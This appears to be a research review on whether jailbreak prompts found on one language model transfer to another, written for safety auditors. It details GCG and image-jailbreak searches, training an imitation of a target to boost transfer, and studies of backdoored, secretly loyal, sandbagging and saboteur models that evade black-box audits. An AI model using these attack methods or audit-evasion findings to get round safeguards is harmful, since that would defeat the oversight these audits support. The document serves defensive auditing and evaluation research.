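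Gupta and colleagues were trying to explain why image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 of these models, using gradients to find images that made a model comply with harmful requests. The images always worked on the model under attack, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even when they shared its image-processing part or language model. Images optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

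In most of these systems, a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a small network called a projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues argue that the picture therefore acts like a perturbation of the language model's internal state, while text acts like an ordinary input. They used GCG to find text strings on pairs of models from the same collection, without any pictures, and tested the strings on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that strings worked better on models built around the same language model.

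They also found that no two of the systems they compared had similar representations of pictures just after the projector. When they skipped the vision encoder and projector and optimised the numbers entering the language model, the attacks carried over. This is good evidence that the models diverge at the projector. But it doesn't follow from the proof. A picture is an input to the whole system, just as a prompt is, so if two vision-language models computed the same function, attack images would carry over between them too.

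Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that an image gives the search too much freedom. There are roughly 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens, but the number of possible images at the size they used has about 1.9 million digits, so a search over images can easily find one that exploits the quirks of a single model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation, because it reports much better transfer from a search that restricts what the image can look like. The two explanations are compatible. The second implies that an auditor who wants transferable prompts should make it hard for the search to fit one model too closely, for instance by requiring each string to work on many requests.

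Schaeffer and colleagues did get partial transfer between nearly identical models. They started four models from the same weights and trained three on extra data. An image optimised on the fourth raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. In another test, they optimised an image on a model after one pass through its training data, then tested it on later versions. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. For images at least, ordinary further training can remove most of the effect, so a developer shouldn't assume that a miss on one version applies to the next. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which covers image attacks on frontier models, likewise cautions against treating results from one version as measurements of another in the same family.

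### What successful strings do to refusal

The function-based argument doesn't explain which shared feature of the models a string exploits. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) suggested an early answer in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* They found that GPT-2 represented optimised strings much like the kind of text the search was meant to produce, so a string might work as a compressed stand-in for that text. They tested strings on only three topics, and GPT-2 had no refusal training.

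Ball and colleagues studied how strings affect the refusal direction in models that do refuse. To find this direction, a researcher records a model's activations (its internal numbers) at the last token of many harmful and harmless requests, averages each group, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding the resulting vector to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

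Ball and colleagues measured three quantities for each combination of a request and a string:

1. How far the request's activations point along the refusal direction before anyone adds the string.
2. How much the string reduces this, which they call the suffix push.
3. How far the string moves the activations in directions at right angles to refusal.

They then fitted a statistical model to predict whether each string would work on requests other than the one it came from. For each of four language models, this used 990,000 combinations. They also fitted it to 9,900 combinations in which strings from Llama 3.2 met requests to Qwen 2.5. The coefficients were:

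| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 strings on Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Shift at right angles | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Each number is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are average. All except the −0.18 are statistically significant. If a string has a 5% chance of working on some request to Qwen, a push one standard deviation stronger would raise this to about 53% for a string found on Qwen and 17% for one found on Llama 3.2. The push is the most consistent predictor, while a larger shift at right angles raises the chance of success in some models and lowers it in others.

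Similarity in wording between the request used in the search and the new request accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) similarly found that GCG strings for Mistral 7B worked on unrelated requests about 51% of the time, with little difference between topics. An auditor probably doesn't need to match the requests used on the source model closely to those planned for the target.

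Most of Ball and colleagues' evidence is correlational, but they also changed GCG's objective to reward a stronger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised success across requests from 1.4% to 2.1%, while two settings lowered it. So the push probably contributes to transfer, though rewarding it directly does little to improve transfer.

This explanation covers only failures that refusal training is supposed to prevent. It can't explain why some of GPT-2's toxic prompts worked on GPT-3, or why two models might both drift from French into English, since neither case involves a refusal. An auditor looking for those failures can rely only on the more general argument about similar functions.

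Llama 3.2's strings did better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2, but this doesn't show that resistant models make better sources, because Qwen is easier to break with strings in general. A fair test would replay strings from both models on the same third model. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, there were too few successes for any of the three quantities to show a significant effect.

### Measuring how similar two models are

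Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a much broader comparison using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models had between 0.5 billion and 70 billion weights and gave 380 ordered pairs of source and target. The researchers applied 33 known ways of disguising a request to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A prompt's strength on a model was its average score over the ten answers, and its success was its highest score.

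They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each model, they recorded the representation of each prompt's last token four-fifths of the way through the layers, then listed the 100 other prompts whose representations were nearest to it. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour links that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. Two models with unrelated lists would score about 0.005. A score of 0.28 means that the models share about 44 of a typical prompt's 100 neighbours, and 0.42 means they share about 59. Like CKA, this measure ignores rotations, and it can compare models with different values of H.

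Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. Their transfer score, the AUROC, is the probability that a random prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed. It is 0.5 if strength on the source doesn't predict success on the target, and 1 if every prompt that worked was stronger on the source than every prompt that failed.

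Very similar models never had a low transfer score. Scores for less similar models varied, and some were high. High similarity therefore seems to be a good sign, but low similarity isn't enough to rule out a source. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six models were that large. They form 15 pairs, three of which are between versions of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama.

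An auditor can use a high transfer score to decide which prompts to replay first, but not to predict how many will work. If only 1% of prompts work on the target, and those are the strongest prompts on the source, the score will be close to 1 even though most of the prompts that worked on the source don't work on the target. The 10,329 prompts also came from an existing collection, so this part of the study measured whether models share weaknesses to known prompts and didn't test prompts found by searching the source. Because Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair of models, their results can't show whether a resistant source is better than a weak one.

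Wertheizer and colleagues measured actual success rates for GCG strings and found a more complicated pattern. Among models of the same family, the rank correlation between CKA similarity and transfer success was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both ranked the model pairs identically. Between families it was −0.34, so strings tended to transfer slightly less well between more similar models. Three other similarity measures also gave positive correlations within families and negative ones between them.

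Differences in the targets' resistance could explain much of this disagreement. In the same study, strings from Qwen 1.5 7B worked on 47 of 100 requests to Mistral 7B but only 5 of 100 to Llama 3 8B, which resisted nearly everything. Strings from Zephyr, OpenChat and Starling, which all descend from an earlier Mistral model, worked on 34 to 45 requests to Mistral 7B, so the related sources did no better than the best unrelated one. Such a large difference in resistance can hide the effect of similarity when researchers compare success rates across families. It has less influence on Angell and colleagues' transfer score, which ranks prompts separately for each target.

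Wertheizer and colleagues also tried to show that similarity causes transfer. They trained models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model, and the success rate of transferred strings on Mistral fell from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also taught the models to refuse more reliably. When the team left out the step that pushed the representations apart, no transferred strings worked, though the model also refused many more harmless requests. The drop in transfer may therefore have come from the refusal training alone.

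### Training a source to imitate the target

If similarity helps, an auditor could try to make the source model more similar to the target. Angell and colleagues did this with open-weight models, training a Qwen model to imitate a Llama model, a smaller Llama to imitate that same Qwen model, and a larger Qwen to imitate a Gemma model. Zou and colleagues had proposed a very similar experiment for Claude and GPT-4.

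The procedure needs only ordinary outputs from the target. The team collected the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the source to reproduce them. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so they added 5,120 examples of the source's own refusals of harmful requests. They sent the target no harmful requests while building the imitation, so an outside auditor could build one the same way without sending the developer anything that looks like an attack until replaying the prompts on the target.

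A single pass through the data made the models noticeably more similar. The similarity between Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B, the model it imitated, rose the most, from 0.28 to 0.42. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the change came early in the pass. Imitating a model from the same family barely changed similarity, perhaps because such models already share much of their training data.

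Transfer improved for all three pairs. Known prompts that were strong on the imitation did better on the target than prompts that were strong on the original source, at every threshold the team used for "strong". The team also ran GCG on each source before and after the training, and the strings it found on the imitation transferred better every time.

It's less clear that the increased similarity caused this. The added refusals may have made the sources harder to break, and the few prompts that still break them might work on many models. Training a second copy of each source on the same refusals and an unrelated model's harmless answers would separate the two effects. An auditor can benefit either way, but if the refusals are the cause, the auditor doesn't need to collect 52,000 answers from the target.

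An imitation also won't match the target in every way. Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama 2 Chat, for example, was far easier to jailbreak with GCG than the original. Some strings that jailbreak an imitation will therefore fail on a target with more robust refusals.

Collecting 52,000 answers would cost only about $130, at 250 tokens per answer and the earlier price of $10 per million output tokens. Training on all the examples takes about as much compute as two single-request GCG searches on the same source, if each example is 300 tokens long. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would be a bigger obstacle, since collecting the answers would take 52 days. The developer's terms of use may also forbid using its model's outputs to train another model. An auditor should read the terms first and ask for permission if necessary, because an account ban would end the replay as well as the training.

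### Picking a source in practice

The best source model depends on why the auditor needs one. Someone who has the target's weights but can't afford to search it can use a smaller model from the same family. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method that learns by trial and error which of 70 known prompt templates to use. Templates chosen on Gemma 3 12B succeeded 87% of the time on Gemma 3 27B, two percentage points less than templates chosen on the 27B model itself. Templates chosen on the 4B model still succeeded 82% of the time.

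Those rates overstate the method's success, because the models in the study complied with about 44% of the requests on average without any template. The method also only chooses among existing prompts, which is easier than finding new ones. Still, the small loss from using a smaller relative is encouraging, and Hofer and colleagues' GCG strings also kept a good part of their success when transferred between sizes of Qwen3. But there was no transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2, so prompts don't always carry over within a family.

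An auditor without the weights can rarely find such a closely related model. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models alongside their closed ones, but outsiders can't measure how similar the open and closed models are. Prompts from an unrelated source model succeed less often. In a small test by Shukla and colleagues, templates chosen on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 21% of the time against xAI's Grok, a closed model, and the rate varied considerably with the settings and even the time of day.

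Searching several sources at once might seem safer than betting on one, but the evidence is mixed. Adding the Guanaco models to the search helped Zou and colleagues on GPT-3.5 and not on GPT-4. For images, Schaeffer and colleagues got no transfer from eight varied models, while eight models that were nearly copies of the target gave almost complete transfer. More sources seem to help if each of them resembles the target. A developer with many saved versions of one model is in a much better position to use this than an outsider. (Separate searches on independent sources have another use, in interpreting misses.)

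A source model's resistance to attack also affects how well its prompts transfer. Prompts that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 contest transferred widely, which is better evidence for this than the comparison between Llama 3.2 and Qwen because the contest tested prompts from different sources on the same targets. But searching a resistant source takes a lot of compute, and GCG may find no prompt that works on it. A sensible compromise is the most resistant model that the auditor's search can still break fairly often, ideally one larger than the target. In the image tests in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, transfer generally improved with larger sources and smaller targets.

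### Comparing models from their outputs

An auditor needs the target's activations to calculate any of the measures of internal similarity, and normally only someone with the weights can get those. The measures can help that person choose a source model that takes less compute to search, but they can't help an outsider, who needs the guidance more.

Angell and colleagues' transfer score, unlike their similarity measure, can be calculated from outputs alone. An outside auditor could run a few hundred known prompts on the target and on each candidate source, have a judge score the answers, and calculate how well each candidate's scores predict success on the target. With 300 prompts, ten answers to each and 500 tokens per answer, the target's output would cost about $15. The auditor would then run the search on the candidate with the highest transfer score.

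The transfer score compares the prompts that worked on the target with those that didn't. Counting how often the two models agree would be misleading. If each model fails independently on 5% of prompts, they still agree on more than 90% of prompts because both usually refuse.

This pilot test works best on targets that fail fairly often. If only 2% of the 300 prompts make the target fail, the auditor has just six successes, and when the estimated score is 0.75, the true score could be between about 0.5 and nearly 1. The pilot prompts also need to resemble the ones the auditor plans to search for, because two models may both be vulnerable to role-play prompts but respond quite differently to optimised token strings.

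The choice of source model may matter less for some methods. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a query-based search guided by a source model, and switching between three source models barely changed its results. If several candidates have close pilot scores, the auditor can reasonably pick the one that takes the least compute to search.

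## What a hit or a miss tells the auditor

A hit is usually much stronger evidence than a miss, however well the auditor chooses the source model. If the target really produces the failure, then it can fail that way, whether the prompt came from a close relative of the target or was generated at random. A miss is harder to interpret, because the target may lack the failure or may have it but not show it on that prompt. A miss is therefore useful evidence that the target lacks the failure only if the prompt would probably have worked on a target that has it.

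### Confirming a hit

The auditor has to rule out a mistake by the judge. If the replay produces 5,000 answers and the automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a target that never fails will appear to fail about 50 times.

Judges can do far worse than that on answers to attack prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges with human labels on answers from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. They would do better on a typical batch of answers, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals. But an auditor checking hits is also working with flagged answers. Judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label, so adding more judges does not replace having a person read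 the answers.

If the judge flags answers to 30 of 100 requests and people confirm 18 of them, the corrected attack success rate is 18%. Checking the flagged answers removes false alarms but doesn't find failures the judge missed, so people should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers. Transfer experiments seem especially prone to false alarms. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often counted any non-refusal as a success, which made transfer look more common than it was.

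The auditor should also run the prompt again. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 plain harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at several levels of randomness. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got a mix of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Even under greedy decoding, 5% to 12% got mixed results, partly because of tiny differences in hardware arithmetic and partly because the judge was inconsistent. In Angell and colleagues' data on disguised requests, nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score within ten answers.

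Larsen recommends up to ten samples to establish how a model usually responds. But an auditor asking whether the target can fail needs to look beyond the usual response, because one real failure in ten tries shows that it can. The auditor also shouldn't withdraw a hit just because it doesn't recur straight away. A prompt that works 5% of the time will produce no hits in ten tries about 60% of the time. The auditor should keep the original answer with its date and settings, then run enough further tries to estimate how often the prompt works.

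Angell and colleagues report the mean and the worst response separately, which helps distinguish prompts with the same mean. Suppose one prompt scores 0.1 for harm on all ten tries, while another scores 0 on nine tries and 1 on the tenth. Both have a mean of 0.1, but only the second produced a fully harmful answer. The success rate of an attack also depends on how many variants the auditor tests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best single variant had a success rate 18 to 33 percentage points below the combined rate for all the tested variants. An auditor who gives the combined rate should also say how many variants it includes.

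An auditor needs to show a gain over the baseline to claim that an attack works, but not to claim only that the failure exists. If the target fails on 4 of 50 tries with a plain request and 6 of 50 with an added string, the auditor has shown that the target can fail, but has almost no evidence that the string contributed. This result may be worse for the developer than a working attack, since ordinary users could run into the failure without trying.

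### How much a miss is worth

The value of a miss follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Let π be the auditor's prior probability that the target has the failure, and m the probability that every prompt would miss even if it does. Assume also that a target without the failure never produces a hit. After a run of misses, the probability that the target has the failure is

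πm / (πm + 1 − π)

An auditor might start with a prior of 50% and assume that each prompt has a 20% chance of transferring if the failure exists. If the prompts succeed or fail independently, the probability of ten misses when the failure exists is 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The formula then gives 0.107 / 1.107, so ten misses lower the estimate from 50% to about 10%.

But prompts from one source model tend to miss for the same reason. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the source is so unlike the target that none of its prompts will transfer, and that otherwise each prompt has the same 20% chance of transferring as before. Now m is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.107, or about 0.464, and ten misses leave the auditor's estimate at about 32%. Replaying more prompts from that source can't bring m below 0.4, so the estimate can't fall below 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%.

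| Prompts that all missed | m | Probability that the failure exists |
|---|---|---|
| 10, all independent | 0.107 | 10% |
| 10 from one source that may be unlike the target | 0.464 | 32% |
| Any number from that source | At least 0.400 | At least 29% |
| 10 from each of three such sources, independent of one another | 0.100 | 9% |
| Any number from each of the three | At least 0.064 | At least 6% |

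Part of the gap between 10% and 32% comes from the drop in each prompt's average chance of a hit, from 20% to 12%. If each prompt had an independent 12% chance, ten misses would leave about 22%, and further misses would bring the figure toward zero. The 29% floor exists only because all the prompts can fail together. This makes 30 prompts from three sources much more informative than 30 from one, which would leave the auditor at 29% if they all missed.

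These inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. A 20% transfer rate is roughly what Jones and colleagues saw between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but Hofer and colleagues' optimised strings worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each prompt has a 2% chance of transferring, ten independent misses lower a 50% prior only to 45%, and lowering it to 10% takes about 109 misses.

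Real sources are also seldom independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Its evidence concerns ordinary errors, such as wrong multiple-choice answers, but failures under attack may well be correlated too. Suppose half of the 40% risk is shared, so there is a 20% chance that no available source resembles the target. If each source otherwise has a separate 25% chance of being useless, its total risk is still 40%, but three such sources can only lower the estimate to about 18%, instead of 6%.

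To replace the assumed 20% with a measurement, the auditor needs a positive control, a model known to have the failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that nobody can weigh a clean result without one. The source model can't serve as the control, because the auditor kept only prompts that worked on it. An older version of the target with a documented case of the failure would be better, as would a model deliberately trained to have it. Replaying the same prompts on the control gives a transfer rate for the formula. That rate will be too high if the control is more similar to the source than the target is, or if the target behaves more carefully when it detects a test. Similarity measures can suggest whether 40% is too pessimistic, but they don't directly give a probability.

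### Zero hits in 100

An auditor can also bound the success rate without a prior. If a share p of all prompts of a certain kind work on the target, the chance that 100 random ones all miss is (1 − p)^100. This equals 5% when p is about 3%, so zero hits in 100 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3%. For zero hits in n prompts, the bound is roughly 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that seeing no events doesn't mean the risk is zero.

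The bound covers prompts that the same search would find on the same source and that the auditor would select in the same way. It doesn't limit how often the target fails for its users. Suppose the target switches to English whenever a French text contains a date, and the source doesn't. Nothing in the search on the source favors prompts with dates, so all 100 of its freestanding prompts may miss. If 30% of users' French texts contain dates, the target fails on those 30%. Kaur makes the general point that without some assumption linking the test prompts to real use, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on how often the target fails in real use.

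Even for the prompts it covers, the 3% assumes independent draws. If the 100 strings come from ten searches, ten strings from each, those from the same search may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the auditor has only ten independent results and the bound is 26%. For milder cases, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of prompts per group and ρ is how strongly results within a group correlate. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 100 prompts are worth about 53 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 5.5%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the grouping for the reported interval.

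If the auditor wants to know how often a target fails on a defined set of prompts, a clean result can be better evidence than a failure. Kaur tests a model on 520 independent prompts and compares the hypotheses that its failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. Finding no failures favours the lower rate by almost 14 to 1. Finding one failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the hypotheses are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, so a test of this size gives much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones.

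### Why replayed prompts rank models badly

When an auditor replays the same prompts on several targets, the target with the fewest hits may not be the safest, because hits also depend on how many failures a target shares with the source. Suppose the source and two targets each fail on 1,000 prompts from a large pool. Target A shares 400 of these failures with the source, and target B shares 50. If the auditor replays 100 prompts drawn at random from the source's 1,000 failures, about 40 will work on A and five on B. A looks eight times as vulnerable, although both targets fail equally often across the pool. Prompts found on a close relative of B could make B look more vulnerable instead.

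Results from three Anthropic models suggest how large the distortion can be. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that persuasive prompts given one try and no feedback succeeded on 0.42% to 7.63% of attempts, depending on the model, an eighteenfold range. A search that adapted to each model's answers succeeded on 5.02% to 8.75%, less than a twofold range. The one-try prompts didn't come from a search on a source model, but like replayed prompts, they didn't adapt to the target's answers. Ranking the models by them would have greatly exaggerated the differences that a persistent attacker would find.

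A low success rate can also mean that a model blocks only the attacks it recognises, in which case an unfamiliar one could still work. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed set of known attack techniques to eight open-weight models. The overall share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Those three may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may have refused because the prompts looked like attacks.

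The judge's errors can make two systems with the same failure rate appear to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers, so the measured failure rate is 60%. On the other, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers, so the measured rate is 46%. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models.

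Low transfer sometimes coincides with real resistance, as with the smaller Llama 2 chat model, but Meade and colleagues had to search that model directly to establish this. Without a direct search, an auditor could replay prompts from several unrelated sources and report the results for each source separately. If the targets rank in the same order for every source, the ranking is more credible, though it still covers only the kinds of prompts replayed.

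### What a report of a clean result should state

Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. For prompt transfer, a reader needs at least the following:

| What the report should state | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The failure, and the rule for counting a hit | A stricter rule produces fewer hits |
| The target's version, the test dates, the system prompt and any filters | The result may not apply to the public product or to later versions |
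| Each source model and its known relation to the target | Prompts from an unrelated source may all miss together |
| The search method, its budget and the rule for selecting prompts | These define the kind of prompt that the bound covers |
| The numbers of searches, prompts, requests and tries per prompt | A hundred prompts from one search are worth less than a hundred from many |
| The exact number of hits, the upper bound and the rate without the prompts | "No significant failures" could mean zero or several |
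| The judge's error rates on this target's answers, checked by people | A judge that overlooks failures makes a target look clean |
| The hit rate on a model known to have the failure | Without it, the reader can't tell what a miss is worth |

For instance, a report might state that none of 100 prompts from 20 searches on two source models worked on the target, and that 15 of the same prompts worked on an earlier version of the target known to have the failure. A reader could then apply Bayes' rule to those numbers with a different prior, or with a lower estimate of how often prompts from those sources transfer.

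In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents gave enough information to tell how strongly the trials depended on one another. A developer already has most of these figures when it finishes a test, so publishing them would take little extra work.

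The auditor doesn't have to publish the prompts, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train against the test. Maple and colleagues withhold theirs but keep the full records for authorised auditors and researchers to inspect. They also withhold each model's results for individual types of harm, because the judge's error rate was still too high to give reliable margins of error.

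## Failures that transfer is unlikely to reveal

Prompt transfer can find only failures that the source and target models share, so searching more source models won't reveal a failure unique to the target.

The clearest case is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^25 possible sequences, and nothing in a source model without the backdoor would steer a search towards the right one.

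*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that Goldwasser and colleagues proved an adversary can plant a backdoor in any class of model so that no efficient test can detect it from queries alone. Their method uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, so finding the trigger by trial would mean forging one. Replaying prompts is a kind of querying, so this limit applies whichever source model the prompts come from. The proof that a backdoor can also be hidden from auditors who can read the weights covers only one, much simpler kind of model. Neither proof is evidence that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a commercial model.

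Training the source to imitate the target doesn't solve this, because the imitation probably won't learn the backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used this gap in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two still differed. One suspect model responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort. The difference was about 204 standard deviations above its harmless-prompt average on prompts that triggered this response, compared with 3.7 on similar prompts that didn't. The team chose a few groups of test prompts to be close to the triggers, so a real auditor might get weaker clues. The method also needs the target's activations, which an outsider doesn't have.

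### Searching models with known hidden behaviour

Researchers test auditing methods by training a secret behaviour into a model and seeing whether auditors can find it. The experiments below show how much auditors can find without access to the model's weights, though they didn't replay prompts found on a source model.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. They did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition, and in at most one in 40 similar conversations that didn't. The auditors tried five black-box techniques with fixed, handwritten prompts and collected 30 answers with each. They found nothing on any model, even when they knew what kind of user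 set off the behaviour. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique worked 17% of the time on one model and less on the others. An automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models also failed to tell them from ordinary models unless it had been told the secret.

The deeper access in that study was to training data, not weights. A monitoring model read samples of 100 training conversations and identified poisoned ones even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as the share fell. An auditor with the data could therefore have quickly found the poisoning that the prompts missed.

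Outside access did much better in Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, who trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its secret. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool:

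| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Conversations grown from 106 fixed starting instructions | 30.9% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |

The fixed instructions are the closest equivalent here to a replayed prompt set, and the agent did slightly worse with them than without. They mostly described high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involved. The agent spent its time on those ideas instead of exploring. The instructions did help with some behaviours. For example, in 41 of 64 runs with them, and 17 without, the agent identified a habit of deferring to users who were wrong.

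The three best tools all count as black-box, and each did better than all five white-box tools. But these three need an interface that lets the auditor write part of the model's answer or leave out the chat format, which many chat products don't offer. They also get their clues from the target itself. One target was trained to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked there, and the agent then found the secret in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A source model without that training would have been unlikely to invent such users.

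Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* with models that denied knowing a secret. Choosing the opening words of the model's answer let a small auditing model guess the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings, and white-box tools helped less.

Neither prompting nor access to model internals worked well in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it can. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring activations, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled the other three models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, in which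 it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too.

Prompt transfer is especially unlikely to reveal sandbagging, because each bad output is just a wrong answer. The first team trained its sandbaggers to copy a weaker model's real answers, so a judge reading a single response had no sign of sandbagging to flag.

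Models that don't hide their behaviour are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations, and a human researcher then identified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the evidence. This is encouraging for black-box testing generally, but the auditor could generate realistic coding tasks and respond to what each model did, which a fixed set of prompts from another model can't do.

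Access to the weights should still help auditors find behaviours with narrow triggers. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, says that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss. AuditBench found that black-box methods did better than white-box ones, but several of the behaviours it tested, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, so an auditor can find them by chatting with the model.

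The way researchers build the test models also affects the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published test models by a different method while keeping each hidden rule the same. One white-box tool, which reads a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers, got better at identifying the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another set of 19 models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. Training that damages general abilities may therefore make this tool look less useful than it would be on a commercial model, though these are only correlations.

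### Abilities the source lacks

A source model can't show a failure that occurs at a point in the task it never reaches. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake at the end of a 30-step task. A source that completes each step correctly 90% of the time gets through all 30 in about 4% of runs, while one that is correct 99% of the time does so in 74%. With the weaker source, the search would score nearly every candidate prompt on a run in which an earlier step had already gone wrong.

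A source model that can't finish a task may do no harm for that reason alone, so it can look safe. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks in sandboxed projects and judged them by what they did to the files and data. In some tasks, the only sign of danger was a warning in a project file, which a model had to find and understand. The study recorded lack of ability separately from a deliberate decision to stop, so that the first wouldn't be mistaken for the second.

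On an older benchmark of openly harmful requests, DeepSeek-V3 and the newer V3.2 complied at similar rates, 22.5% and 25.0%. On an older test of planted instructions in agent tasks, the rates were 38.1% and 87.2%. The figures don't explain this larger gap, but an auditor who searched V3 could miss many of V3.2's failures, even though the models are closely related.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) reports that models that did better work were also more likely to carry out harmful actions under attack. The pattern can reverse when there is no attacker. In *AgentCanary* (2026), agents caused harm through their own bad decisions in 20.0% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and 61.8% with GLM-4.7-Flash, a much lighter model. A weak source model may therefore produce plenty of failures to replay on a stronger target, but many will be blunders the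 target doesn't make, and the failures that require skill won't appear.

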